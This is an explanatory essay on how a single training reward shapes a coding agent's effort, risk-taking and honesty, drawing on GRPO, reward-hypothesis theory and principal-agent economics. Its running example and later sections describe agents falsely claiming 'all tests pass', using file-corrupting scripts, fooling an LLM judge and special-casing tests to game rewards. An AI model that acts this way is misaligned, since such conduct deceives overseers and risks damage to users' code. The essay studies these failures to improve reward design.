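# How a single reward sets an agent's effort, risk-taking and reporting

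## What does a reward do in training, and which decisions does it reach?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a system by scoring its attempts at a task, without giving it worked answers to copy. A scoring rule turns the result of each attempt into a number, and a training program adjusts the system so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Researchers used the method on board games and robots long before they applied it to large language models. They trained language models first on tasks such as mathematics problems, then on longer jobs such as fixing software, searching for information and buying a product on a website.

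An *agent* here is an AI system that takes a series of actions to complete a task and then reports what it did. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. For a language model, the policy is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given all the text so far. An *episode* is one attempt at a task, from the instruction to the closing message; many papers call it a "trajectory" or "rollout". The *reward* is the number that scores the attempt, and the *designer* is whoever sets the rule for computing it. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) notes that in many real tasks the reward arrives only at the end and depends only on whether the agent reached the goal.

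Take a coding agent with a small job. A billing program prints wrong due dates, and the agent has to fix it. After the agent stops, a set of hidden tests runs on the code, and the episode scores 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. Along the way the agent makes three decisions:

- Effort: it can run the program's own full test suite, which is slow, and repair whatever turns up, or it can stop after the first fix that looks right.
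- Risk-taking: it can edit the faulty function by hand, or run a script that rewrites every date in the code base at once. The script is quick and often works, but it sometimes corrupts files that had nothing to do with the job.
- Report: it writes a closing message, which may or may not match what it did.

The designer has one number with which to influence all three.

### One training update

A common way of turning that number into learning is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Two years on, *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as a common foundation for training agents. One update goes like this:

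1. The training program runs the current policy several times on the same task. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question.
2. It scores each episode.
3. It subtracts the group's average score from each episode's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the episode's *advantage*, a measure of how much better or worse the episode did than its siblings.
4. For every token the agent wrote, it computes the direction in which to nudge the network's parameters so as to make that token more likely. It multiplies this direction by the advantage, adds up the results and moves the parameters accordingly.

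In symbols, with $r_i$ the reward of episode $i$, $G$ the number of episodes in the group, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $\pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})$ the probability of token $a_{i,t}$ given the text $h_{i,t}$ before it:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}, \qquad \Delta\theta \propto \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})$$

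A positive advantage makes every token in the episode more likely, and a negative one makes them all less likely. The advantage has an index $i$ for the episode but no index $t$ for the token, so good and bad steps in the same episode get the same advantage.

The published algorithm also averages over the length of each output, limits how far one update can move a probability, and penalises drift from a reference model. Some later versions drop the division by the standard deviation, as *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports. None of these features ties the reward to a particular step.

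Now suppose the coding agent makes four attempts at the billing bug.

| Episode | Full test suite | Method | Closing message | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | runs it | hand edit | "Fixed, all tests pass" (true) | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | skips it | hand edit | "Fixed, all tests pass" (never ran them) | 1 | +0.58 |
| 3 | skips it | script | "Fixed, all tests pass" (never ran them) | 1 | +0.58 |
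| 4 | runs it | hand edit | "One test still fails" (true) | 0 | −1.73 |

The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, which gives the advantages in the last column. In episode 3, the agent skipped the checks, used the method that can do damage, and ended with a false statement about its own work. Each of those choices gets the same +0.58 as the sound repair in episode 1. In episode 4, the agent tested its work and reported the result truthfully, but the update makes both behaviors less likely, along with the faulty fix.

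We can calculate the size of the effect in a toy model where each decision is an independent coin flip that starts at 50:50. We apply the update, averaged over the four episodes, to the log-odds of each decision with a step size of 1, which is far larger than anyone would use. The chance that the agent runs the full suite falls from 50% to 43%, as does the chance that it reports truthfully, while the chance that it uses the script rises to 54%. In a real network the decisions share parameters, so their probabilities would not change as independently as they do here.

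If all four episodes had passed, training would not have changed any of the agent's decisions, including those in the careful success and the reckless one. When every reward in a group is the same, every advantage is zero, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) describes.

### Credit assignment

*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which of the agent's decisions earned the reward, and the basic form of GRPO does not address it. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, described this kind of training as "sucking supervision through a straw". He complained that a model may take several wrong turns before it reaches the right answer, and training then reinforces every wrong turn along with the correct steps.

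He also called it noise, and that is the accurate word. Noise averages out. Consider one yes-or-no decision that the agent takes with probability $p$. Write $R_1$ for the average reward of episodes in which it says yes and $R_0$ for the average when it says no, with everything earlier in the episode held the same. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, the average push on the log-odds of "yes" is proportional to

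$$p(1-p)\,(R_1 - R_0)$$

Over many groups, the luck of particular episodes averages out, leaving the difference the decision makes to the score. Suppose the hand edit passes the hidden tests 85% of the time if the agent then runs the full test suite and 80% if it doesn't. Suppose the script, which also repairs faulty dates that a hand edit would miss, passes 90% of the time with the suite and 60% without. An agent that picks the two methods equally often passes 87.5% of the time when it runs the suite and 70% when it doesn't. Training over many groups therefore makes the agent more likely to run the suite, even though the group in the table had the opposite effect.

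How much harm the noise does along the way has to be measured. *TRIAGE* (2026) hand-labelled every step of six episodes from training runs of a 7-billion-parameter language model. The episodes were chosen to cover different outcomes, so they give little evidence of how common each pattern is. In one, the agent had to put toilet paper on a holder in a simulated house. It succeeded after 22 steps, of which 10 were redundant repeats and 4 were decisive, and GRPO credited all 22 steps equally. Another successful episode took 34 steps, of which 20 were redundant, including 15 consecutive inspections of the same fridge.

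*TRIAGE* argues that thousands of such episodes would bias the agent towards idle inspection, but its own measurements suggest a weaker effect. Plain GRPO cut the average length of a completed household episode from 43.9 steps to 24.5, and of a completed shopping episode from 14.8 to 8.0, so on balance training removed wasted steps, presumably because attempts that loop fail more often. When the researchers added a second language model to label each step by its role, and adjusted the credit to match, the lengths fell further, to 21.9 and 6.8, and success in the household tasks rose from 79.6% to 87.5%. On this evidence, uniform credit looks slow and wasteful, but it doesn't seem to push the agent in the wrong direction.

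Methods that assign credit to individual tokens or actions have their own problems. The older algorithm PPO trains a second network to predict, at each point of an episode, how well the episode will end, which gives each token a distinct signal (*FIPO*, 2026). That network is typically about as large as the policy, which is why *DeepSeekMath* did without it, and in the *TRIAGE* experiments PPO beat GRPO by only about two points on the household tasks. Other methods compare actions that different episodes took from the same situation. *AdaStep* (2026) shows that luck can still affect the credit these methods assign. In one group of four episodes, such a method gave the same cleaning action an advantage of 4.13 in the episode where the agent went on to succeed and −0.74 in each of the three where it later failed.

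A language model can also grade the steps, but then the results depend on how good the grader is. With a weaker judge, *TRIAGE* did worse than plain GRPO on both the household and the shopping tasks. Karpathy recalled a run in which the trained model found a string of nonsense letters that its judge gave full marks.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) analyses groups that contain both passes and failures under a pass/fail reward. The credit summed over all tool-call tokens is negative when the failed episodes contain more of these tokens per turn than the successful ones. The test runs in the table follow this pattern, with +0.58 from episode 1 and −1.73 from episode 4 adding up to −1.15, although the designer never meant the reward to target testing. But an agent that is stuck may call more tools because the attempt is already failing. A negative total therefore does not show that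 calling fewer tools would raise the score, which is what $R_1 - R_0$ measures.

### What "incentive" means here

A reward gives an agent an incentive for a behaviour if training on the reward makes the behaviour more likely on average, that is, if $R_1 - R_0$ is positive for it. In the running example, the agent has no incentive to make either true or false claims in its closing message, because the hidden tests run only on the code. Training could still shift the agent's habit in either direction by chance. If the grader reads the message and believes it, overclaiming can raise the score, so the reward can create an incentive to overclaim.

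None of this implies that the agent wants reward. In the update above, the training program uses the reward to change the network after the episode ends, and the number never appears in the text the agent reads. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it, and that it is not in general what a trained agent pursues.

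Others think an agent that does pursue reward is a real possibility. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal and leads to high-scoring behaviour without roundabout reasoning. Whether an agent pursues reward matters a good deal for how it behaves after training, but much less for which behaviours training strengthens, since an agent that wants a high score and an agent that merely has a habit of writing "all tests pass" can produce the same episodes and get the same updates. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* similarly says that reward hacking, which is scoring well by means the designer did not intend, is common but could come from several quite different motives.

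Defined this way, an incentive depends on what the agent does elsewhere in the episode. Go back to the pass rates for the hand edit and the script. If the agent always runs the full suite afterwards, the script is better by 5 percentage points; if it never does, the script is worse by 20. For an agent that runs the suite with probability $q$ after either method, the incentive to use the script is

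$$0.05\,q - 0.20\,(1-q) = 0.25\,q - 0.20$$

which is negative below $q = 0.8$ and positive above it.

Suppose the designer decides that the agent checks too little and adds a small bonus for running the suite. The bonus is the same for both methods, so it does not favour the script directly. But if it raises $q$ from 0.5 to 0.9, the incentive to use the script rises from −0.075 to +0.025, and further training will push the agent towards the script, which can corrupt files, including files that no test covers. A bonus meant to increase effort would then also increase risk-taking. If the full suite raised the pass rate by the same number of points under both methods, $q$ would cancel out of the formula and the bonus would not affect the choice of method.

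Anyone who sets such a reward therefore needs to know when a change meant to affect one decision also affects the others, and whether a different way of rewarding the agent could prevent these side effects.

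## Is the difficulty that reward is one number, or that it sees too little?

In the running example, a bonus for testing could push the coding agent towards the risky script. One possible reason for such side effects is that the reward is a single number. Another is that the number depends on too little. Two episodes that end with the same code get the same score, no matter how the agent produced it or what it wrote in its closing message.

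These diagnoses call for different remedies. If the trouble is that reward is only one number, the designer should give the training program several. If the trouble is that the number depends on too little of what the agent does, the designer should look at more of it, because several numbers computed from the same hidden tests would not help.

### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further, arguing that we can understand intelligence itself, including perception, language and social skill, as serving the maximisation of reward. They also argued that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and a preference for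 or against risk.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal has to be like for the reward hypothesis to hold. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between *histories*, a history being the whole sequence of what the agent observed and did. Chance affects how an episode turns out, so the preferences also have to cover lotteries, which give each history some probability. Four of their conditions, or axioms, come from the classical theory of expected utility by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

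- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the designer prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a designer who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: the preference between A and B stays the same when the designer mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the designer's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

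If the designer's preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility function $u$ that gives each history a number, and the designer always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. It takes one line to turn utility into reward. When the agent takes step $t$ after history $h$, pay it the change in utility, writing $h \cdot t$ for the history with $t$ added at the end:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

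Over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total is the utility of the complete history minus a constant. One number per episode can therefore express any goal that meets the four axioms, as long as whoever computes the number can see the whole history.

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning uses something narrower, a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state and action. To get one, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call *temporal γ-indifference*. Suppose that either of two histories could follow a step $t$. The axiom requires that putting $t$ in front of both should only rescale the designer's preference between them, by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. Utility then splits into a payment for the step and a discounted utility for the rest:

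$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The fifth axiom thus concerns how much of the past the reward must depend on, while the other four concern whether a single number is enough at all. This distinction is useful when looking at the counterexamples.

### Paying for each right action

Suppose the designer knows what the agent should do in every situation and can see what it does. For this case, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give a reward of 0 for each right action and −1 for each wrong one. An agent that takes only right actions gets a total of 0, the maximum, and any chance of a wrong action lowers its average total. If every episode has the same number of actions, a reward of 1 for each right action and 0 for each wrong one has the same effect, because it only adds a constant to every total. If the agent can choose when to stop, a reward of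 1 for each right action would also reward it for prolonging the job.

The billing bug involves three decisions. The designer could keep the hidden tests and add 1 point for running the full test suite, 1 for using the hand edit, and 1 for a closing message that matches the log of commands. The training program would still receive one number per episode.

| Episode | Hidden tests | Points for right decisions | New reward | New advantage | Old advantage |
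|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: tests, hand edit, true message | 1 | 3 | 4 | +1.34 | +0.58 |
| 2: no tests, hand edit, false message | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.45 | +0.58 |
| 3: no tests, script, false message | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.34 | +0.58 |
| 4: tests, hand edit, true message | 0 | 3 | 3 | +0.45 | −1.73 |

The new reward makes testing and truthful reporting more likely and the script less likely, whereas the old reward did the opposite in this group. The long-run incentive to use the script falls from $0.25q - 0.20$ to $0.25q - 1.20$, where $q$ is the agent's chance of running the suite. The new incentive is negative for every $q$, so more testing still makes the script somewhat more attractive, but no longer enough for the agent to favor it. Any reward above 0.05 for the hand edit would have been enough, since the script can add at most 5 percentage points to the pass rate.

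A single reward can therefore govern several decisions at once, as long as it depends on all of them. But the designer has to know which method is right and check the message against the log. This approach doesn't work for the repair itself, because a designer who already knew the right edit wouldn't need the agent, so the hidden tests are still necessary.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) automated this kind of design. Its algorithm takes a known environment and a list of acceptable policies, and uses linear programming either to find a Markov reward that makes those policies optimal or to show that none exists. The researchers tested it in a four-by-three grid with a goal square and a fire square, where the agent slips sideways on 35% of its moves. Both policies on the list were extremely cautious near the fire. With the constructed reward, a standard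 learning algorithm soon found one of them. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned behaviour that did not quite match, because that reward makes different policies optimal. The researchers recognise that the comparison favours the constructed reward, which already contained a great deal of information about the answer.

### A task that no Markov reward can express

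The same algorithm sometimes finds that no suitable reward exists. Abel and colleagues proved that for some environments and sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward makes every acceptable policy optimal and every other policy worse. Their simplest interesting case has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the ones that use each action in exactly one state.

Honest reporting has the same structure. Suppose the agent first runs the tests or skips them, then writes either "I ran the tests" or "I did not run the tests". The designer accepts either choice about testing as long as the message is true. A Markov reward gives $x_1$ for running the tests or $x_0$ for skipping them. If the state at the time of writing contains no record of that choice, the reward for the message is $y_1$ for "I ran" or $y_0$ for "I did not", regardless of what the agent did.

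| What the agent does | What it writes | Total reward | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| runs the tests | "I ran the tests" | $x_1 + y_1$ | yes |
| skips them | "I did not run the tests" | $x_0 + y_0$ | yes |
| runs the tests | "I did not run the tests" | $x_1 + y_0$ | no |
| skips them | "I ran the tests" | $x_0 + y_1$ | no |

The two honest totals add up to $x_1 + x_0 + y_1 + y_0$, and so do the two dishonest totals. The designer therefore cannot choose the four payments so that both honest policies earn more than both dishonest ones. If the two honest policies tie for the highest total, the two dishonest policies tie with them.

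Yet one number solves the problem if it depends on both choices, such as a reward of 1 when the message matches the log and 0 when it doesn't. Bowling and colleagues show that Abel's case violates the fifth axiom, the one about memory. We can see why in the honesty version, where the designer prefers "I ran the tests" after a run and "I did not run the tests" after a skip, and rescaling can't reverse a preference. A language-model agent's state can be all the text so far, which lets a Markov reward depend on the whole episode. But a grader that reads only the closing message has the same limitation as the table.

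*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that a second number can sometimes stand in for the missing memory. It uses two Markov rewards, sets a minimum for each, and accepts every policy that reaches both minimums. In the honesty version, an episode scores one point for skipping the tests and one for writing "I ran the tests". Honest episodes score exactly 1, while dishonest ones score 0 or 2, so requiring a score of at least 1 and at most 1 picks out the honest policies.

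Miura proves that a designer can separate any set of acceptable policies from the rest by using enough rewards, each with a minimum threshold, if all the policies are deterministic and the designer doesn't try to distinguish policies that behave identically. This proof doesn't cover language models, which choose their outputs at random. An agent that flips a coin for each of the two choices scores 1 on average and so passes both thresholds, but it lies half the time. Adding more rewards doesn't rule this agent out, because none of them depends on whether the agent's message matches what it did.

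Abel and colleagues found such cases in nearly every setting they tested. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and checked whether each set had a Markov reward. The proportion without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer who doesn't know where the agent will work may be unable to write the reward.

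### What a single number cannot express

Requiring only that a reward make the wanted policy optimal is a weak standard, because training in a complicated environment seldom finds the optimal policy. Skalse and Abate therefore count a task as expressed only if the reward ranks every pair of policies as the designer would, including pairs of flawed ones. They examine three classes of task and find that most tasks in each class cannot be expressed with a Markov reward.

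The first class is multi-objective tasks. The designer has several rewards $R_1, \dots, R_k$ and ranks policies by some rule that uses the average total each policy earns on each reward. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if a weighted sum does:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i R_i(s,a)$$

A weighted sum fixes the rate at which one objective trades off against another. If corrupting a file subtracts ten times as much reward as passing a test adds, that ratio holds for every policy, however much damage the policy already does. Except in degenerate cases, a weighted sum therefore cannot express ranking policies by their worst objective, or maximising one objective while keeping another above a floor.

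Letting the reward depend on more of the episode doesn't help here. Suppose the designer wants the highest pass rate among policies that corrupt files in at most 1% of jobs. Whether a policy can take a risk in one job and stay within that limit depends on how often it corrupts files in all the others, and the record of one episode doesn't contain that information. Bowling and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the axioms. Such a constraint can violate independence and continuity, which must hold for a single-number reward to express the goal, even if the reward depends on the complete history.

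Risk-sensitive tasks are different. In Skalse and Abate's example, a designer prefers a reliable 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. The standard way to model such caution is to apply a concave function, such as a square root, to the total reward. They prove that Markov rewards generally cannot express the transformed total. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories alike and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their totals can differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor.

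The proof has an exception for environments shaped like a tree, in which only one path leads to each state. An agent whose state is all the text so far is in such an environment. Skalse and Abate consider the exception minor because building the reward would take detailed knowledge of the environment, and the result would not carry over to another. But a designer who scores complete episodes can take the square root of each score without a model of the environment. The reliable option then earns 2.24 and the gamble 1.66 on average. One number is enough in this case, as long as it can depend on the whole episode. A penalty on the variance across episodes is harder, because variance, like the 1% limit, is a property of many episodes.

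Skalse and Abate also introduce *modal* tasks, which concern what the agent could do. One example is "always be able to return to the start". For the coding agent, the counterpart would be "always be able to restore the original files". If the agent deletes the only backup and nothing goes wrong, the tests still pass. In a known environment, the designer can list the states from which recovery is possible and reward the agent for staying in them. No single ordinary reward does this in every environment, unless the task does not really depend on what is possible. The difficulty is that the designer lacks information about the environment.

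### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) answered Silver and his co-authors in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They accept that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of goals, but object that weights can't express some priorities. Their main example is a *lexicographic* ordering, in which a second goal matters only when options tie on the first.

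Suppose a designer ranks policies lexicographically, first by how rarely they corrupt files and then by how often they pass the tests. The designer approximates this ranking with a reward that subtracts 100 points for a corrupted file and adds 1 for a pass. Policy A corrupts files 0.1 percentage points less often than policy B, but it also passes 20 percentage points less often. The designer prefers A, but the reward ranks A below B because A gains an average of 0.1 points per job from corrupting fewer files and loses 0.2 from passing less often. A larger penalty would rank this pair correctly but would still misrank other pairs with a smaller difference in corruption.

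Lexicographic orderings violate continuity. A defender of the reward hypothesis can accept this and reply that continuity is reasonable and strict priority is not, because strict priority would require the designer to give up almost all useful work to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of damage. That reply is somewhat convincing for files, but less so for goals that people hesitate to compare at all. Bowling and colleagues point out that being indifferent between an apple and a banana is not the same as having no preference between justice and mercy, and completeness allows only indifference. The same problem applies to *Reward is enough*, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states explicitly that accepting the reward hypothesis excludes goals that are incomparable or incommensurable.

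Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate rewards help when preferences change. An agent that receives them can learn how its actions affect each goal, including goals that currently carry little weight, and can adapt quickly. An agent that has only received the combined total cannot tell which part came from which goal. One answer is to state the current priorities in the task's instructions and compute the reward from them, so that a single number trains the right behaviour for each set of priorities that comes up. The agent would still have little guidance when it meets priorities that training never covered, so the objection holds as a claim about how fast an agent learns and adapts.

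The two sides also disagree about which approach is more general. Silver and his co-authors treated multi-objective and risk-sensitive methods as solutions to special cases, and expected a general solution based on a single reward to cover them. Vamplew and colleagues reply that using one reward is itself a special case of using any number of rewards. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, partly support this reply by listing lexicographic, constrained and risk-sensitive goals as more expressive than Markov reward. But they compare these goals with a reward that has no memory, and some of the advantage disappears when a single reward can depend on the whole episode.

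### Four sources of coupling

For an agent such as the one in the billing example, having only one number is a real limit when the designer's priorities have no fixed exchange rate or concern many jobs together. Most of the examples above fail for another reason, which is that the reward does not depend on something the designer cares about. Training adds a difficulty that the theorems leave out, since they compare finished policies and take no account of how the agent learns. Together these give four ways in which a reward meant for one decision can affect another:

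- Decisions the designer cannot observe. The log shows that the agent ran the test suite, but not whether it thought about the output. Two episodes that look the same to the designer have to get the same reward, so the designer can influence the hidden part only through its effect on something visible, such as the pass rate, which other decisions also affect.
- Coarse credit assignment. Even with the improved reward, the faulty fix in episode 4 gets the same +0.45 as the honest message beside it. A training run has a limited number of groups in which such errors can average out, and a decision that the agent seldom takes gives it few chances to learn.
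- A fixed exchange rate between goals. A payment of 0.06 for the hand edit is enough in the billing example. On a job where the script adds 30 percentage points to the pass rate, the same payment leaves an incentive of 0.24 to use it. A payment above 1 would rule the script out everywhere, including on jobs where it is harmless and nothing else works.
- Rewards for reports that also change the value of acting. Suppose the designer pays 1 if the hidden tests pass and another 0.5 if the agent correctly predicts whether they will. An agent with a 10% chance of passing does best to predict failure, and earns 0.55 on average. If it works until its chance is 50%, it earns 0.75. The extra work is worth 0.2, where the tests alone would have made it worth 0.4, because a hopeless attempt is easy to predict.

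## How does a reward set how much work an agent does, and on what?

The coding agent has a limited number of tokens to use on the billing bug. Some of its work helps the hidden tests pass, and some has no effect on their results, such as backing up files before an edit or reading the rest of the code to see what else depends on the faulty function. A reward for passing the tests affects both how the agent divides its work between these two kinds and how much work it does in total. Economists analysed the first effect in human employees decades before coding agents existed.

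### Two tasks, one of them measured

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discussed a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests did not measure, such as curiosity and good writing.

In the model, a teacher puts effort $t_1$ into basic skills and $t_2$ into higher-order thinking. This costs the teacher $C(t_1,t_2)$ and is worth $B(t_1,t_2)$ to the employer. The employer sees only a noisy test score, $t_1$ plus an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate $\alpha$ for each point. The teacher puts more effort into a task until one more unit costs as much as it earns. With subscripts for derivatives, so that $C_1$ is the cost of one more unit of $t_1$:

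$$C_1 = \alpha, \qquad C_2 = 0$$

Under the second equation, the teacher still teaches some higher-order thinking, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people willingly do some work without extra pay. The teacher does this unmeasured task up to the point where it becomes a burden.

The employer looks for the rate that maximises the benefit minus the cost of effort, minus what it takes to compensate the teacher for an uncertain income. With $r$ for the teacher's risk aversion, this is

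$$B - C - \tfrac{1}{2} r \sigma^2 \alpha^2$$

Suppose the employer raises $\alpha$ slightly, so that $t_1$ changes at the rate $t_1'$ and $t_2$ at the rate $t_2'$. Since $C_2$ has to stay at zero, $t_2' = -(C_{12}/C_{22})\,t_1'$. Since $C_1$ has to rise in step with $\alpha$, $t_1' = 1/(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})$. At the best rate, a further small rise gains nothing:

$$(B_1 - \alpha)\,t_1' + B_2\,t_2' - r\sigma^2\alpha = 0$$

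Putting the first two results into the third gives Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula:

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

The numerator is the value of one more unit of the measured task, minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If the score is noisy and the teacher dislikes risk, the denominator is larger, which lowers the rate further.

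For an agent that is indifferent to risk, $r = 0$ and only the numerator matters. Suppose both tasks are worth 1 per unit, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the changes in the agent's care on each task from the level it takes unpaid. Suppose these changes cost $\tfrac12(d_1^2 + d_2^2) + 0.5\,d_1 d_2$, where the last term makes each task more costly when the agent does more of the other. The agent responds to a rate $\alpha$ on the first task with $d_1 = 4\alpha/3$ and $d_2 = -2\alpha/3$, and the net gain is $\tfrac23\alpha(1-\alpha)$.

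| Reward | Change in task 1 | Change in task 2 | Benefit | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per unit of task 1 | +1.333 | −0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 0.5 per unit of task 1 | +0.667 | −0.333 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 1 per unit of each task | +0.667 | +0.667 | 1.333 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

If there were no second task, the right rate would be 1, which is what a unit of the first task is worth. With the second task, a rate of 1 produces no gain. A rate of 1/2 gives the largest gain possible without measuring the second task, but this is only a quarter of the gain from measuring and rewarding both.

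The best rate depends on the sign of $C_{12}$. If work on one task makes the other easier, so that the last term of the cost is $-0.5\,d_1 d_2$, the best rate is 1.5. The employer should then pay more for the measured task than it is worth, because paying for it also leads the agent to do more of the unmeasured one.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case where the best rate is zero. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail. If the builder's cost depends only on total effort, any bonus for speed leads the builder to neglect detail entirely. If the house is worthless without some attention to detail, the owner should pay a fixed price and ask the builder to balance speed and detail sensibly. This holds even when the builder is indifferent to risk.

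### From wages to training

Displacement applies fairly directly to AI agents. Tokens used to pass the tests can't also be used to read the surrounding code. A language model also starts a training run with habits from earlier training, such as making backups, which are equivalent to unrewarded care. But a reward for passing can increase care as well as displace it, because running the program's full test suite raises the pass rate and may also reveal damage that the hidden tests miss.

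Several other parts of the model don't apply to training. The fixed part of a wage persuades someone to take the job, but an agent in training can't turn the job down, and a constant added to every reward cancels out when the advantage is computed. Where the model recommends a fixed wage, the equivalent is to leave that job out of training, or to stop training early, while the agent's habits are still good.

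The training update favours a higher average reward, so the agent needs no compensation for risk. Noise in the score slows learning, but it is no reason to lower the rate. Holmstrom and Milgrom say that their analysis doesn't depend on risk aversion. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2014) studies a remedy that does. In it, an employer measures two tasks but doesn't know which one the employee finds easier. If the employer picks the weights at random after the work is done, a cautious employee balances the two tasks as insurance. An agent that maximises its average reward has no need for insurance, and would respond to random weights much as it would to their average.

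The last difference is that a teacher weighs the rate against a personal cost of effort, while an agent in training has no such cost unless the designer supplies one. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so halving every reward leaves every advantage unchanged, and a rate of 0.5 has the same effect as a rate of 1. To weaken the incentive, the designer has to add something that counters it, such as a penalty on each token or a larger penalty for drifting away from the reference model. The drift penalty works rather like the cost in the example, since for small changes it grows with roughly the square of the change.

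### Is neglect of unscored work inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026) apply the 1991 model to AI systems in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They claim that any agent trained against an evaluation that leaves out some aspects of quality will put too little effort into those aspects, whatever the training method.

In Wang and Huang's model, quality has $N$ dimensions, of which the evaluation covers $K$. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort to maximise a weighted sum of all the dimensions. Let $w_i$ be the designer's weight on dimension $i$, $r_i$ the weight in the reward, and $\lambda$ how far the reward, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the agent. The agent's weight is $\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i$ on a covered dimension and $(1-\lambda)w_i$ on an uncovered one. Their *distortion index* is the agent's weight divided by the designer's. It is lowest for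 the uncovered dimensions, so they get less than their share of the effort.

That much follows from the assumptions, but they are strong. Each kind of effort improves only one dimension, which rules out work that serves two purposes, such as running the test suite. Wang and Huang accept that such overlap would weaken the effect. The budget is also fixed, but an agent in training can learn to use more tokens. If it does, more work on the tests need not mean less work elsewhere.

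They also count any single score as covering one dimension, no matter how much of the work the evaluator looked at. This conflicts with their own formula. If the reward includes every dimension at the designer's weight, then $r_i = w_i$ for every $i$, so the agent's weights equal the designer's and there is no distortion, even though the reward is a single number.

Wang and Huang present the index as a way to predict problems before release, but it has to be compared across dimensions. A covered dimension with an index above 1 can get too little effort if another dimension's index is much higher, although the paper states that it gets too much. Suppose three dimensions are equally valuable, with $w_i = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, and the reward puts 1.5 on the first, 10 on the second and nothing on the third. The indices are then 1.25, 5.5 and 0.5. If quality is the square root of effort, the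 agent's effort on each dimension is proportional to the square of its weight, which here equals its index. The first dimension gets about 5% of the effort, where the designer would want a third, because the second takes 94%.

Wang and Huang's other main claim is that tools make the distortion worse. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. An evaluator who can check five dimensions per tool covers 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. Wang and Huang conclude that distortion must grow as coverage falls, but their model doesn't support this. With $\lambda$ still at 0.5, returns still square-root and values still equal, setting $r_i = w_i$ on the covered dimensions leaves the agent 5.1% short of the best achievable quality when the evaluation covers half the dimensions,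 but only 0.5% short when it covers 1%. Less coverage can mean less distortion because the model assumes that the agent follows the designer's priorities in the right proportions where nothing is scored.

That assumption is unsafe for a real agent, whose habits may be poor to begin with, so neither the reassuring result nor the alarming one is established. Wang and Huang report no experiments, but they propose a useful one, which is to give the same model more and more tools and measure the quality of the work that the evaluation ignores.

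### What a price on tokens does

*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) treats the division of effort separately from its amount. It considers a language model that receives its reward function through a prompt and has a fixed computing budget. The reward determines the proportions of the output, and a larger budget increases every part of the output without changing those proportions. Some proportions cannot be produced by any reward. For example, suppose the reward can depend only on the number of passing tests, and a unit of work adds one pass when spent on a real repair but two when spent on special-casing the tests. Then no reward that rises with passes will get the agent to do any real repair.

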